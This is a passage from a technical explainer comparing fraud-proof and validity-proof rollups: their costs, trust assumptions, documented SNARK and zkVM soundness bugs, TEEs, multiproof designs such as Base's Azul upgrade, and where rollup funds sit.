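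Suppose instead that the computation costs $10,000 and everything else stays the same. The $97 for delay, disputes and verification now hardly matters, and the break-even overhead drops from 107 to 10.01. The optimistic design costs about $110,000. With an overhead of 30, far lower than the several hundred estimated for Ethereum blocks, the validity design costs about $310,000. Delay and disputes would have to cost more than $200,000 for the validity design to be cheaper.

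A validity proof has even more trouble competing on cost when there are fewer watchers. With one watcher, the optimistic design costs about $20,000 in total, so to match it, a proof would have to cost little more than running the computation a second time. A company training an AI model also keeps its processors busy around the clock, so it lacks the idle time that makes a rollup's prover look cheap compared with its watchers.

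## What must be trusted and what must keep running

Both designs reject false results only under certain conditions. Fraud proofs require someone to be checking, and able to act, during every challenge window, while validity proofs require the cryptography and the software that implements it to be correct.

### What fraud proofs need

An optimistic system rejects every false result if, in every challenge window, at least one honest party

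- runs the computation and compares its result with the claim;
- can get the data it needs to do so;
- has the money for the deposit and the transaction fees;
- can get its messages to the referee before its clock runs out.

The referee's implementation of the machine must also be correct, because it decides the last step of every dispute.

Having a watcher in every window for years is harder than having one today. Suppose ten parties watch a rollup and each is down a tenth of the time. If their outages are independent, all ten are down at once only one ten-billionth of the time. But watchers often run the same software and may all miss the same upgrade, and an attacker can wait for that to happen.

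A volunteer with one server can detect a false claim on Arbitrum One, but posting a rival claim requires a deposit of 3,600 ether, or $10.8 million at $3,000 per ether. A volunteer who can't raise that sum has to rely on someone richer to challenge the false claim.

If an operator posts a false root and keeps the batch data secret, challengers might suspect fraud but could not re-run the batch to work out the correct root. StarkWare points out that an operator can therefore steal from an optimistic system when data is missing. Optimistic rollups prevent this by publishing their batches on the base chain.

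### What validity proofs need

A validity system rejects every false result if

- the proof system is sound against any computing power an attacker could muster;
- the equations leave out nothing that a correct run must satisfy;
- the verifier's code carries out every check;
- the contract holds the fingerprint of the right program;
- at least one participant in any trusted setup destroyed their part of the secret.

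Validity proofs don't require anyone to watch for false results. Most of the conditions they depend on are set when the system goes live, and a flaw in any of them remains until somebody finds it.

Users still need the data to act on the state. In the earlier example of four accounts, Cai proves his balance of 70 with the hashes h4 and h12. If Ana pays Ben, h12 changes, and Cai can't prove his balance against the new root until he learns the new h12. An operator that kept this data to itself could freeze Cai's money but couldn't spend it without a valid transaction from him. A permanent freeze would be as bad for Cai as a theft, but the operator would gain nothing from it unless it could extort a ransom.

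### When something stops

If the operator stops posting results, withdrawals stop in both designs. Some rollups let anyone take over. On an optimistic rollup, the replacement needs only an ordinary node and a deposit, because a node that has run the batches has already computed the state root. On a validity rollup, the replacement also needs the hardware and software to produce proofs.

Proving can fail even with plenty of hardware. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes a bug in SP1 Hypercube, a version of Succinct's zkVM. A RISC-V jump instruction adds two numbers and clears the lowest bit of the sum to get an address. SP1 Hypercube did not clear the bit, so its prover crashed on programs that relied on that step. Nobody could use the bug to prove anything false, but an attacker might have used it to halt a system. Compilers almost never produce jumps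 that need the bit cleared, and Succinct has fixed the bug. A similar fault in an optimistic rollup's dispute program would not delay an unchallenged claim, because that program runs only in a dispute.

An optimistic system that nobody watches keeps accepting claims on schedule, and users may have no way to tell that nobody is checking them.

| What goes wrong | Fraud proofs | Validity proofs |
|---|---|---|
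| Nobody posts results | Withdrawals stop | Withdrawals stop |
| Nobody can produce proofs | No effect, unless disputes use proofs | Withdrawals stop |
| Nobody watches | A false result can become final | No effect on correctness |
| The operator withholds data | A false result can become final | Users may be unable to withdraw |
| The base chain censors messages | A false result can become final | New results have to wait |

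Users can therefore lose their money if a watcher is missing, while a missing prover only delays them. At 5% annual interest, a three-day halt costs the owner of $1 million about $411. The halt would have to last twenty years for the lost interest to reach $1 million.

### StarkWare's argument and the optimistic reply

StarkWare argues that an optimistic rollup accepts a new state if no one challenges it, so anyone who can disrupt the dispute process can steal funds. An attacker who controls a majority of Ethereum's validators could do this. Against a validity rollup, the same attacker could delay new results or return the chain to an earlier valid state, but could not get an invalid state accepted.

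In an earlier version of the argument, from about 2019, StarkWare also predicted that rational attackers were "bound to break the system" once an optimistic rollup held enough money, because the cost of attacking it doesn't rise with the amount it holds.

The week-long window in an optimistic rollup could give other users time to expel the attacker, but only if thousands of people agreed on a change to Ethereum's software within about five days. Nobody has yet had to attempt this under such an attack. A validity rollup doesn't need such a coordinated change to keep false results out, so StarkWare is right on this point.

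In either design, a flaw in the code that checks the computation takes the same effort to find whether the contract holds a million dollars or a billion. StarkWare's claim that nobody can steal from a validity rollup, however large the prize, assumes that the proof verifier has no such flaw. An optimistic rollup's referee runs one instruction of a simple processor, so far more programmers can review it than can review a proof system. An attack on a faulty referee also takes days and happens in public, while a forged proof needs only one transaction.

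Arbitrum One still held billions of dollars in July 2026, about seven years after StarkWare's prediction. This is only partial evidence for fraud proofs, because a committee also had the power to intervene.

### Bugs in proof systems

StarkWare says that validity proofs "guarantee with math" that every transaction is valid. *What Don't We Know? Understanding Security Vulnerabilities in SNARKs*, a 2024 study by Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues, notes that many people think of SNARKs as "just math". But the study collected 141 vulnerabilities in real implementations and sorted them by where they arose. Nearly all the bugs in the equations were missing constraints, which let a prover use values that no correct run could produce.

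The rollup zkSync Era had a flaw of this kind in 2023. According to ChainCatcher's *The security agency ChainLight received a $50,000 bounty from Matter Labs* (2023), the security firm ChainLight found the flaw on 15 September and reported it four days later. A dishonest operator could have altered the transactions in a batch and still produced a proof that the contract accepted. Blockworks' *ChainLight saved zkSync Era from $1.9B exploit* put the possible loss at 100,000 ether, which it valued at $1.9 billion. But ether was trading below $2,000, so that amount was worth less than $200 million. An attacker would also have needed the operator's signing key or access to its servers, and would have had to wait 21 hours for the money.

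A second such bug turned up in audited code on 27 July 2025. ZKsync's *Incident Report* explains that the rollup checks a product of several pairings by computing one pairing at a time and passing the running product along. The commitments linking these steps left out the running product, so a dishonest prover could have replaced it between steps and made an invalid input look valid. The developers stopped producing proofs so that nothing more would become final, and deployed a fix on 1 August. Nobody had exploited the bug.

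Verichains' *Discovering and Fixing a Critical Vulnerability in Polygon zkEVM* shows how much damage a missing constraint can do. The equations did not force certain inputs to be below 2^64, and Verichains used this to forge a proof that replaced the rollup's state root with zero, erasing every balance.

Recursion is another source of bugs. LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* describes a valid-looking proof that 42 is a prime number. To produce it, researchers stopped a primality test before it had tested anything, inserted the answer they wanted, discarded the rest of the run and marked what remained as complete. The first layer of recursion should have checked that the program had finished, but it didn't. The researchers used the same trick to produce a valid-looking proof that they knew the secret key to Bitcoin's first reward address.

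In *SP1 Security Update* (January 2025), Guibas reported that proofs checked directly on Ethereum were safe from this trick because the last stage included the missing check. But SP1 had two other soundness bugs, one in code that two audit firms had reviewed and the other in a shared library called Plonky3. Succinct froze the contracts that directed proofs to the old verifiers and told users to upgrade. The Ethereum Foundation warns that having every zkVM depend on a single proof library would be risky, since one mistake could break them all.

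More flaws have emerged since. L2BEAT lists a critical bug in the zkVM RISC Zero, fixed in October 2025, that let a dishonest prover write to any location in a program's memory. OSV's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (April 2026) describes a new flaw in SP1's recursion.

### Leaving a value out of the hash

The Plonky3 bug was a mistake in the Fiat–Shamir transformation: the programmers left some of the prover's values out of the hash that generates the verifier's questions. Suppose the verifier's last check is

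*a* + *bv* = 0,

where the prover supplies *v*, and *a* and *b* depend on the random questions. If *v* goes into the hash, changing it also changes *a* and *b*, so the prover can only guess. If the programmer leaves *v* out, the prover can compute *a* and *b* first and then set *v* = −*a*/*b*. The check passes even if the statement is false.

OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports this mistake in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. An attacker could have used it to prove false statements, such as that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample. The developers fixed all six between October 2025 and March 2026, usually by changing one or two lines of code. OtterSec says the mistake recurs partly because academic papers tend to describe the interactive protocol and leave the programmer to decide what to hash. In software built from many modules, each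 team may also assume that another has hashed a value. Ordinary tests miss the mistake because they run an honest prover.

Solana, a blockchain that is not a rollup, had the same flaw in its ZK ElGamal program, which checks transfers between encrypted balances. Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) says that a researcher reported the flaw on 10 June 2025. An attacker could have minted unlimited tokens or emptied somebody's confidential balance. Engineers disabled confidential transfers the next day and the whole program on 19 June. Hardly anyone was using the feature, and there is no known exploit. The Solana Foundation had confirmed another bug in the program on 16 April that also allowed arbitrary forged proofs.

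In April 2026, OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk’s PLONK* described a related flaw on the live network of Dusk, a blockchain whose currency had a market value of about $60 million. The verifier took four values from the prover and never checked them against the commitments it already held, so a dishonest prover could have minted any amount of the currency.

### The first verifiers that attackers exploited

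For years, researchers found such bugs before any known thief did. According to zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, that changed in early 2026, when attackers emptied a small mixing pool called Veil and rescuers emptied a lottery called Foom. In both cases, the developers had skipped the last step of the trusted setup.

Both services used Groth16. The prover sends three hidden numbers, *A*, *B* and *C*, and the verifier uses pairings to check that

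*A* × *B* = α × β + *x* × γ + *C* × δ.

Here *x* comes from the public inputs, and α, β, γ and δ come from the setup. The software gives γ and δ the same placeholder value until somebody completes the setup by contributing a random number. With γ = δ, an attacker can copy *A* = α and *B* = β from the public verification key and set *C* = −*x*. The last two terms then cancel, so the equation holds for any public inputs, even without a witness.

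Rekt News' *Default Settings* dates the Veil theft to around 20 February. The attacker emptied the pool of about $5,000 by making 29 false withdrawals of 0.1 ether each in one transaction. Days later, people trying to protect Foom's money used the same method to remove nearly all of it from contracts on Base and Ethereum before a thief could. zkSecurity put the amount removed at about $1.4 million, and Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026) put it at $2.26 million.

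Neither service was a rollup. The absence of known thefts is also weaker evidence for private systems than for rollups. Anyone with a rollup's data can re-run its batches and detect a false root, but a zero-knowledge system that hides its data may also hide a forgery. zkSecurity notes that nobody knows whether anyone exploited an old counterfeiting bug in Zcash.

### Security levels that relied on a conjecture

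Even with correct code, a proof system can be insecure if its cryptography is weaker than its designers believed. Many hash-based systems have set their parameters using a conjecture that mathematicians disproved in 2025.

The conjecture concerns the low-degree test FRI. The verifier looks at only some positions in the prover's list, so it can establish only that the list is close to a low-degree polynomial. If the list differs from every low-degree polynomial in at least a fraction δ of its positions, *t* checks miss this with probability about (1 − δ)^*t*.

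FRI also uses random numbers to combine lists, so designers need to know that bad lists will rarely combine into a good one. Veridise's *Proximity Gap and Correlated Agreement* explains the property they rely on, the *proximity gap*, which means that either very few of the possible combinations are close to a low-degree polynomial or all of them are. Let ρ be the polynomial's number of coefficients divided by the length of the list. Mathematicians have proved the property for δ up to 1 − √ρ. The conjecture extended it almost to 1 − ρ, the point where every list counts as close to some polynomial.

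If the list is twice as long as the table, ρ is 1/2, and a cheating prover survives each check with probability 0.71 under the proven bound or 0.5 under the conjecture. Ignoring other sources of error, reducing the chance of surviving every check to 2^-128 takes 256 checks under the proven bound and 128 under the conjecture. A designer who trusted the conjecture could halve the number of checks and make the proof much shorter.

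Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, proved that the conjecture is false, along with two related ones. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026), in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, gave a simpler counterexample. It applies close to the limit 1 − ρ, so it leaves room for a weaker conjecture, such as the one Crites and Stewart proposed, that would still allow fewer checks than the proven bound requires. Disproving the conjecture lowers the security that designers can claim, though it is not the same as forging a proof. If a system advertised at 100 bits of security really has 80, as Kadianakis warned was possible, forging a proof takes about a million times less work than its users thought.

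The Ethereum Foundation now asks zkVM teams for security based on proven bounds. Kadianakis set a target of 100 bits of security by the end of May 2026, with proofs of at most 600 KiB. By the end of the year, teams were to reach 128 bits with proofs of at most 300 KiB and formally argue that their recursion is sound. In *zkEVM Security Sprint*, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) moved the second deadline up to early December.

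OpenVM's July results were at 100 bits of security. In August, the Ethereum Foundation wrote in *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) that deployed systems have the full 128-bit security they aim for only if the conjectures hold. In the same post, it launched a public contest in which people use AI agents to raise the proven security of one test problem to 128 bits, and the proof checker Lean verifies every entry. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the wider questions, for which the Foundation offers a prize.

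Pairing-based systems don't use this conjecture, but the December warning about the curve BN254 raises a different problem for them. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reported that the Foundation said Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe. But a rollup whose contract checks proofs on BN254 relies on the same curve as the privacy services the Foundation told people to leave. Anyone who could uncover the numbers hidden in curve points could recover the secrets of a trusted setup, even if every participant had destroyed their part.

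### Bounties and formal verification

Developers pay outsiders to report bugs. Matter Labs, which develops zkSync, paid ChainLight $50,000 for the 2023 bug. Immunefi's *zkSync Insufficient Proof Verification Bugfix Review* records a $200,000 reward for a bug in the older rollup zkSync Lite that would have let an attacker mint tokens. These rewards are small next to what a thief might take, so bounties also rely on researchers' honesty and on thieves' fear of getting caught.

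With *formal verification*, engineers write a mathematical proof that software meets a precise specification, and a program such as Lean checks the proof. This can rule out whole classes of bugs that tests miss. 蕃新聞's *以太坊leanVM完成形式化驗證 後量子轉型目標提前至2028年底* (2026) reported in November that leanVM, a very small zkVM for combining signatures, had been verified end to end. The Ethereum Foundation is also running a three-year, $20 million programme to verify larger zkVMs.

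Somebody still has to check that the specification describes the intended behavior. In 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified 62 of SP1 Hypercube's instructions. Gunton found complete, correct proofs for 51 of them. One theorem assumed that the same number was both 0 and 1, and since anything follows from a contradiction, Lean accepted the proof. Other theorems described instructions that load two or four bytes as if they loaded one, and several proofs were unfinished or missing. The project had also assumed without proof that the zkVM handles memory consistently.

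AI has made the proofs much less work to write. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct used Anthropic's models to formalise thirty pages of new cryptography. The work took one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas experts often need ten times as long, and it exposed an error in one of the paper's claims. Most of the human effort went into the definitions. The models sometimes swapped "for every" and "there exists", or described an attacker weaker than a real one. Lean can't catch such mistakes, because it only checks that a proof establishes the statement as written.

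### Emergency councils

Audits and proofs have not ruled out bugs, so many rollups let a committee overrule their contracts. On ZKsync, three of the Security Council's twelve members can freeze the protocol for 12 hours to seven days, depending on how long a fix takes. ZKsync's governing bodies can then approve an emergency upgrade. Arbitrum One's Security Council can correct a wrong ruling during the grace period after a dispute.

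This means ZKsync still needs a watcher. Anyone can re-run the transactions during the three-hour delay before a batch becomes final, and somebody must do so for the council to learn of a forged proof in time. The rollup is still better protected than one that relies on watchers alone, because a thief needs both a bug in the proof system and three hours in which nobody notices or the council fails to act.

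Users have to trust the council in both designs. Members who can replace a faulty verifier before a thief withdraws the money can also install one that accepts their own false claims. Requiring more signatures makes such abuse harder, but it also makes it harder to reach enough members in an emergency. With a low threshold, a few members can delay everyone's withdrawals. Delaying upgrades would let users leave before a bad one took effect, but a thief could use the same delay to exploit a bug.

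Rollups can reduce this trust by limiting what the council may do. For example, a contract could let the council settle a claim only when two independent checks of it disagree, so the council could not overturn a result that both checks support.

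## Hybrid designs and the rollup industry's move toward proofs

Rollups can also combine fraud proofs and validity proofs. Some accept claims by default and require a validity proof only when somebody objects. Others use a *multiproof*, which checks the same claim by two or more independent methods, so that a bug in one method doesn't necessarily cost users their money. Base, the rollup with the most money on it, replaced its interactive fraud proofs with a combination of the two in May 2026.

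### Settling a dispute with one validity proof

Succinct built OP Succinct Lite for rollups that run Optimism's software. A claim goes through these steps:

1. The operator posts the new state root and a deposit, but no proof.
2. Anyone who gets a different root can challenge the claim by putting down a deposit of their own. They don't have to supply any evidence.
3. The challenge starts a new clock. Before it runs out, the operator or anyone else must submit a validity proof of the claim.
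4. If a valid proof arrives, the claim stands and whoever supplied the proof collects the challenger's deposit. If none arrives, the contract rejects the claim and the challenger collects the operator's deposit.

If nobody challenges the claim, it becomes final when the window closes, and nobody has to make a proof.

Kailua, from the company RISC Zero, has challengers produce the proofs instead of the operator. The operator commits to state roots at regular points within the batch as well as at the end. A challenger re-runs the batch, finds the first wrong root, and submits a validity proof that the correct root before it leads to a different root. This proof covers only the computation between two neighbouring roots, so it takes less work than proving the whole batch.

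If the proving software crashes, as SP1 Hypercube's did on some programs, the outcome depends on who has to supply the proof. An OP Succinct Lite operator whose prover crashes can't defend a correct claim, so any challenger can defeat it. Under Kailua, both correct and false claims would survive because nobody could prove them wrong.

Either way, a single validity proof covers every step at once, replacing the dozens of moves that bisection can take. The contract also no longer needs its own copy of a processor to run the last disputed step. Base says the contract that did this in its old system was very difficult to build and became hard to maintain.

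The challenge window can't shrink nearly as much, because L2BEAT allots only one of the window's seven days to the dispute itself. But a single message is harder to delay than a long exchange, because an attacker would have to keep one transaction off the chain for the entire period instead of holding back each of many moves for a few hours.

In the cost model, the dispute cost *D* becomes *ac* + *v*, the cost of making and checking one proof. The rollup in the earlier example costs $1 an hour to run. With a proving overhead of 300, a dispute costs $301 instead of $20,000. If the chance of a dispute is one in 10,000, the expected cost of disputes falls from $2 to three cents. The total falls only from $109 to about $107, because users still wait seven days for their money.

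The bigger saving is in deposits. In Base's old system, a full-length dispute could tie up hundreds of ether, and at $3,000 per ether, each hundred is worth $300,000. When one proof settles the whole dispute, a challenger's deposit only has to cover the cost of that proof, so that nobody can make the operator produce proofs for free. Many more people can therefore afford to challenge a false claim.

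These hybrids still need somebody to check every claim, and they also need a sound proof system, because an operator who could forge a validity proof could defend a false root against any number of honest challengers. The hybrids have attracted little money so far. In May 2026, L2BEAT's *Summary* listed BOB, which used Kailua, with $87 million, and Morph, an optimistic rollup that uses SP1, with $32 million.

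### Requiring two proofs of the same claim

Let *p* be the chance that an attacker gets a false result past one proof system in a given year, and *q* the chance for another system. If the contract accepts a claim only when both systems support it, and the two failures are independent, the attacker's chance of beating both is *pq*. With *p* = 2% and *q* = 5%, that is 0.1% a year, or once in a thousand years on average.

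The price is that both systems must be working whenever the rollup needs a proof. Suppose the same two numbers are also the chances that each system is out of service at a given moment. Both are running 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% of the time, so the rollup stalls the other 6.9%. In general, the chance of a stall is

*p* + *q* − *pq*.

A contract that accepts a proof from either system has the opposite problem:

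| Rule | A false result gets through | Correct results stall |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first system | 2% | 2% |
| Only the second system | 5% | 5% |
| Both must agree | 0.1% | 6.9% |
| Either is enough | 6.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring both is usually better for a rollup that holds a lot of money, because users lose only a little interest during a short stall but can lose all the money they have in the rollup if it accepts a false state root.

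The product *pq* is only right if the failures are independent. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance that a single mistake breaks both systems. The chance of accepting a false result is then about 0.6%, six times the figure in the table, and improving either system alone will barely reduce it.

Two zkVMs can easily share such a mistake. According to L2BEAT's *ZK Catalog*, SP1 and OpenVM both build on the Plonky3 library, where researchers found the Fiat–Shamir bug described earlier. In February 2026, all six zkVMs that secured any funds used a pairing-based proof on the curve BN254 as their final step. A rollup that required proofs from both SP1 and OpenVM would be protected against a missing constraint in one of them, but not against an attacker who could break BN254.

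Two proof systems may also check the same faulty program. If a rollup's node software miscalculates a balance and both provers run it, both will prove the wrong balance. Ethereum's Sepolia trial reduces this risk by proving runs of two separately written programs, but it uses OpenVM for both proofs.

### Trusted execution environments

A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is hardware that isolates a program from the rest of the computer and from whoever operates it, and signs a statement of which code it ran. This way of checking a computation has little in common with a validity proof. Base uses Nitro Enclaves, the TEE in Amazon's cloud.

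When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the program loaded into it. The program holds a signing key that never leaves the enclave. Amazon's system signs a document, called an *attestation*, that ties the key to the program's hash. A contract on Ethereum checks that the document's signatures lead back to Amazon's root certificate and that the hash belongs to the agreed program. If so, it adds the key to a list. From then on, the enclave can re-run a batch and sign the resulting state root, and the contract only has to check an ordinary signature from a listed key.

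This takes relatively little computation because the enclave runs the program once, at close to normal speed, and doesn't have to express the run as equations. A validity proof of the same run might take several hundred times as much computation.

The signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware and the company behind it. Base points out that attackers with physical access to some TEEs have extracted information through side channels, such as a chip's power use or timing. Renting the TEE from a cloud provider makes physical access harder for outsiders, but users must then trust the provider. Anyone who obtained a listed key could sign a false root, and checking the signature would not reveal that the root was false.

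A TEE still works well alongside a validity proof. Stealing a key from Amazon and exploiting a missing constraint in a zkVM to forge a proof are separate attacks, and neither makes the other easier. The product *pq* is therefore a more reasonable estimate for this pair than for two zkVMs that share a library and a curve.

### Buterin's two-out-of-three proposal

In a 2025 roadmap for rollup finality, Vitalik Buterin proposed that rollups use a TEE, a validity proof and a fraud proof together, and accept a state root when any two of the three support it. If the TEE and the validity proof agree, the root is final immediately. If only one of them supports it, the root must also survive a challenge window of about a week.

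A fraud proof system supports a root only by failing to overturn it during the challenge window, so any pair of checks that includes it is slow. A rollup that required both a fraud proof system and a validity proof, with no third check, would keep the week-long wait. The TEE provides a second check alongside the validity proof within minutes. It can't decide the outcome alone. If Amazon or Intel turned dishonest, it would still have to defeat one of the other two checks to get a false root accepted, and those two could finalise a correct root without the TEE.

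Requiring two out of three reduces both kinds of failure. With three independent systems that fail at rates *p*, *q* and *s*, the chance that at least two fail is

*pq* + *ps* + *qs* − 2*pqs*.

If the validity proof fails 2% of the time, the fraud proof 5% and the TEE 10%, at least two of them fail together 0.78% of the time. The rollup stalls at the same rate if the systems are out of service that often. Although the TEE is the least reliable of the three, adding it makes the rollup far less likely to stall than requiring both of the others, which would stall it 6.9% of the time. But adding the TEE also makes the rollup accept a false result more often, 0.78% of the time instead of 0.1%.

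A stall may only slow withdrawals. If the validity prover is down, the TEE and the fraud proof can still finalise a root, but they take a week.

### What Base replaced

Base's old system used interactive fraud proofs. From October 2024, anyone could post or challenge a claim about Base's state. Base's *Proof System*, the specification of the new design, gives two reasons for replacing it. Withdrawals took at least seven days, and someone had to challenge every false claim. An attacker could therefore post more false claims than the honest side could afford to dispute, and one might become final. A committee could intervene, but Base did not want to depend on it permanently.

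The upgrade that replaced it is called Azul. A claim now works as follows:

1. A program called the proposer takes the next range of rollup blocks and asks a TEE to run them. According to L2BEAT's *Base Chain*, each claim covers 600 blocks.
2. The TEE re-runs the blocks and signs the resulting state root.
3. The proposer compares this root with the one its own node computed. If they match, it posts the claim and the signature to a contract on Ethereum, with a deposit of 0.05 ether, or $150 at $3,000 per ether.
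4. The claim also includes a root for every 30 blocks. Anyone can re-run the blocks and compare these roots with their own.
5. Anyone can then submit a validity proof, made with SP1, that either supports the claim or shows that one of its roots is wrong.

Only approved provers can supply the TEE signature, but anyone can supply a validity proof. They can also use one to post a claim that has no TEE signature at all, so withdrawals don't depend on the approved provers' cooperation. The time until a claim becomes final depends on the evidence behind it:

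| Evidence for the claim | Wait at launch | Wait since late June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TEE signature only | 7 days | 5 days |
| Validity proof only | 7 days | 5 days |
| Both | 1 day | 1 day |

To make the one-day route possible, Base also had to remove 3.5-day delays from two other contracts that handle withdrawals. Those delays would otherwise have applied even to claims with both kinds of evidence.

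### When the two proofs disagree

A validity proof overrides a TEE signature. If somebody steals a TEE key and posts a false root, a challenger can find the first wrong root in the claim and prove what it should have been. The proof covers 30 of the claim's 600 blocks, so it takes about a twentieth of the work of proving the whole claim. If the challenge stands until the window closes, the contract rejects the claim and gives the deposit to the challenger.

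A TEE signature can't override a validity proof, but anyone can challenge a forged validity proof by submitting an honest one that contradicts it. If two proofs of different results for the same blocks both pass verification, the proof system is broken, and Base's contract permanently shuts off its validity verifier for all claims. Base calls this a *soundness alert*. The same rule applies to contradictory TEE signatures.

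This meets one of the technical requirements for Stage 2, L2BEAT's highest rating, because the contract can detect a bug in a prover without a committee. L2BEAT still rates Base at Stage 1. Base's Security Council and a committee controlled by Coinbase, the company that started Base, can together replace the contracts with no delay. The Coinbase committee can also change the list of approved TEE provers by itself.

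The one-day route follows the "both must agree" rule, so a thief would need to break both the TEE and SP1. Base (2026) makes the same point in its Azul announcement, but only about fast withdrawals. After five days, the contract accepts a claim with either kind of evidence, so a thief who has broken only one can succeed if nobody objects in time. Buterin's proposal is stricter, because a root with only one fast proof would also have to survive an independent fraud proof system.

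Base describes Azul as a shift from an optimistic system to a validity system, since every claim now needs a proof, but L2BEAT still classifies Base as an optimistic rollup. L2BEAT's label fits the five-day route better, because that route's safety depends on somebody watching. The watcher's job is now much easier. An attacker who once needed only enough money to post false claims must now first steal a TEE key or forge a validity proof, and a defender no longer needs hundreds of ether or dozens of transactions to respond.

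### The upgrade in operation

Base's *Overview* gives the upgrade's activation time as 18:00 UTC on 28 May 2026, and Bankless' *Base Deploys Its Azul Upgrade on Mainnet* (2026) reported the launch the same day, so 28 May is the right date. Other published dates include Base's original target of 13 May and L2BEAT's date of 26 May. The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization* reported that multiproofs were live by 21 May, but the Base post it relied on says only that Base planned to launch them.

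The next day, withdrawals stopped. According to Pingoru's *Base Mainnet Withdrawal Delay* (2026), a fault in a TEE enclave halted new claims, and Base needed almost 36 hours to fix it. Anyone could in principle have posted claims with validity proofs instead, but Base's proposer doesn't use validity provers in normal operation, and apparently nobody else was ready to step in. The "either is enough" rule can prevent a stall only if somebody keeps the second system running. L2BEAT recorded another gap of more than 23 hours between claims on 8 and 9 October.

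Base (2026) wrote in June that users rarely made one-day withdrawals because the validity proof cost too much to generate. Its next upgrade, Beryl, therefore shortened the usual wait from seven days to five. Base argued that the wait now only has to give people time to notice a faulty prover and disable it, rather than time for a long dispute.

A rough calculation shows why Base might not want to pay for a validity proof of every claim. OpenVM's preview version can prove an Ethereum block of up to 60 million gas for about 0.28 cents. Base aims to process a billion gas a second, and proving all of it at the same price per unit of gas would cost at least $1.5 million a year. Cutting a withdrawal from five days to one saves users $548 per million dollars at 5% annual interest, so they would have to make about $2.7 billion in one-day withdrawals a year before their savings matched the cost of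 proving. Base processes less than its target today, which would lower that cost, but its prover may be more expensive to run than OpenVM's preview version.

### Where the money is

In his 2021 guide to rollups, Buterin predicted that optimistic rollups would probably win in the short term for general-purpose programs, while validity rollups would win for payments, exchanges and other specialised uses. In the medium to long term, he expected validity rollups to win for all uses as the technology improved.

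In his November 2024 talk *Real State of L2s*, L2BEAT's founder, Kiepuszewski, said that most chains built on top of Ethereum had no working proof system and relied on a committee's signatures. The rollups L2BEAT now lists have moved past that stage, but most of their money is still on chains that accept a claim unless somebody challenges it.

The table below combines L2BEAT's May figures with the October figures from its *Value Secured*. It uses the May classification for every rollup except Base, and leaves out Taiko, which had $12 million in October. The last column includes only the assets that a false state root could release directly.

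| How the rollup checks claims | 6 May 2026 | 25 October 2026 | Bridged from Ethereum, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive fraud proof | $30.3 billion | $12.3 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Base's TEE signatures and validity proofs | – | $15.0 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Validity proof only after a challenge | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Validity proof for every claim | $4.0 billion | $3.4 billion | $2.3 billion |

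Two changes account for nearly all of the $18 billion drop in value under interactive fraud proofs. Base, which had $12.45 billion in May, left the category, and the value on Arbitrum One fell from $15.7 billion to $10.1 billion. About $27.5 billion, or 89% of the October total, still depended on somebody challenging false claims. Rollups that prove every claim had about 11% of the total in both May and October. They had a larger share, about 24%, of the money that came in through the rollups' own bridges, shown in the last column.

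Buterin's prediction about specialised uses has held up well. On the day L2BEAT recorded its May figures, Lighter, an exchange that uses validity proofs, handled 983 user operations a second. Base handled 120, and Arbitrum One and OP Mainnet handled about 15 each. These figures overstate the gap, because an order on an exchange can be a much smaller operation than a transaction on a general-purpose chain, but Lighter also held $1.08 billion in October. Lighter's equations are written only for its exchange, which avoids the extra computation needed to prove a general-purpose processor.

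Some general-purpose chains have switched as well. Mantle, the largest rollup in the bottom row of the table with $1.3 billion, uses SP1 Hypercube to prove its claims. Seidl's *What is the difference between a ZK rollup and an Optimistic rollup?* still listed Mantle as optimistic in May, but L2BEAT classified it as a validity rollup that month. Seidl also reports that nearly every new rollup announced since 2024 has chosen validity proofs. Counting new chains favours validity proofs more than counting money does, because most new chains are small.

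Several older validity rollups, meanwhile, have failed to keep their users, even though their proof systems protect those users from a false state root. Polygon announced in 2025 that it would shut down Polygon zkEVM during 2026, and Matter Labs announced the same for zkSync Lite, its first rollup. In February 2026, L2BEAT still counted $33 million secured by Polygon's proof system and $60 million by zkSync Lite's, but neither rollup is on its October list. Loopring, ZERO Network and an early Aztec rollup called zk.money disappeared from the list between May and October, as did BOB, the hybrid that used Kailua, though this alone doesn't show that they closed.

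### Announced plans

Arbitrum and Optimism have made plans to use validity proofs, but in May their main chains still ran interactive fraud proofs. According to Seidl, Optimism's roadmap includes fraud proofs settled by validity proofs, while Arbitrum is researching validity proofs and has optional support for them in chains built with its software. Seidl expected most large optimistic rollups to become hybrids eventually, but didn't expect any live chain to migrate soon. Succinct's *Base Adds ZK Proofs to Base Azul with SP1* lists Optimism and Arbitrum among the ecosystems adopting SP1. Succinct sells proving services, and its list doesn't show that either project's main chain relies on SP1 to release money.

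Base has gone further, since its validity proofs can already overturn a false claim. It says it aims to use them for every claim and finalise withdrawals within minutes, but it has not set a date. It plans to add other zkVMs, make proving faster, and shorten the waits as it gains confidence in the technology. The one-day route is rarely used, which suggests that cost is still an obstacle even for a rollup with $15 billion.

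Ethereum's developers also want to use validity proofs for Ethereum's own blocks. The main chain doesn't yet rely on such proofs, and the proposal EIP-8025 would make them optional at first.

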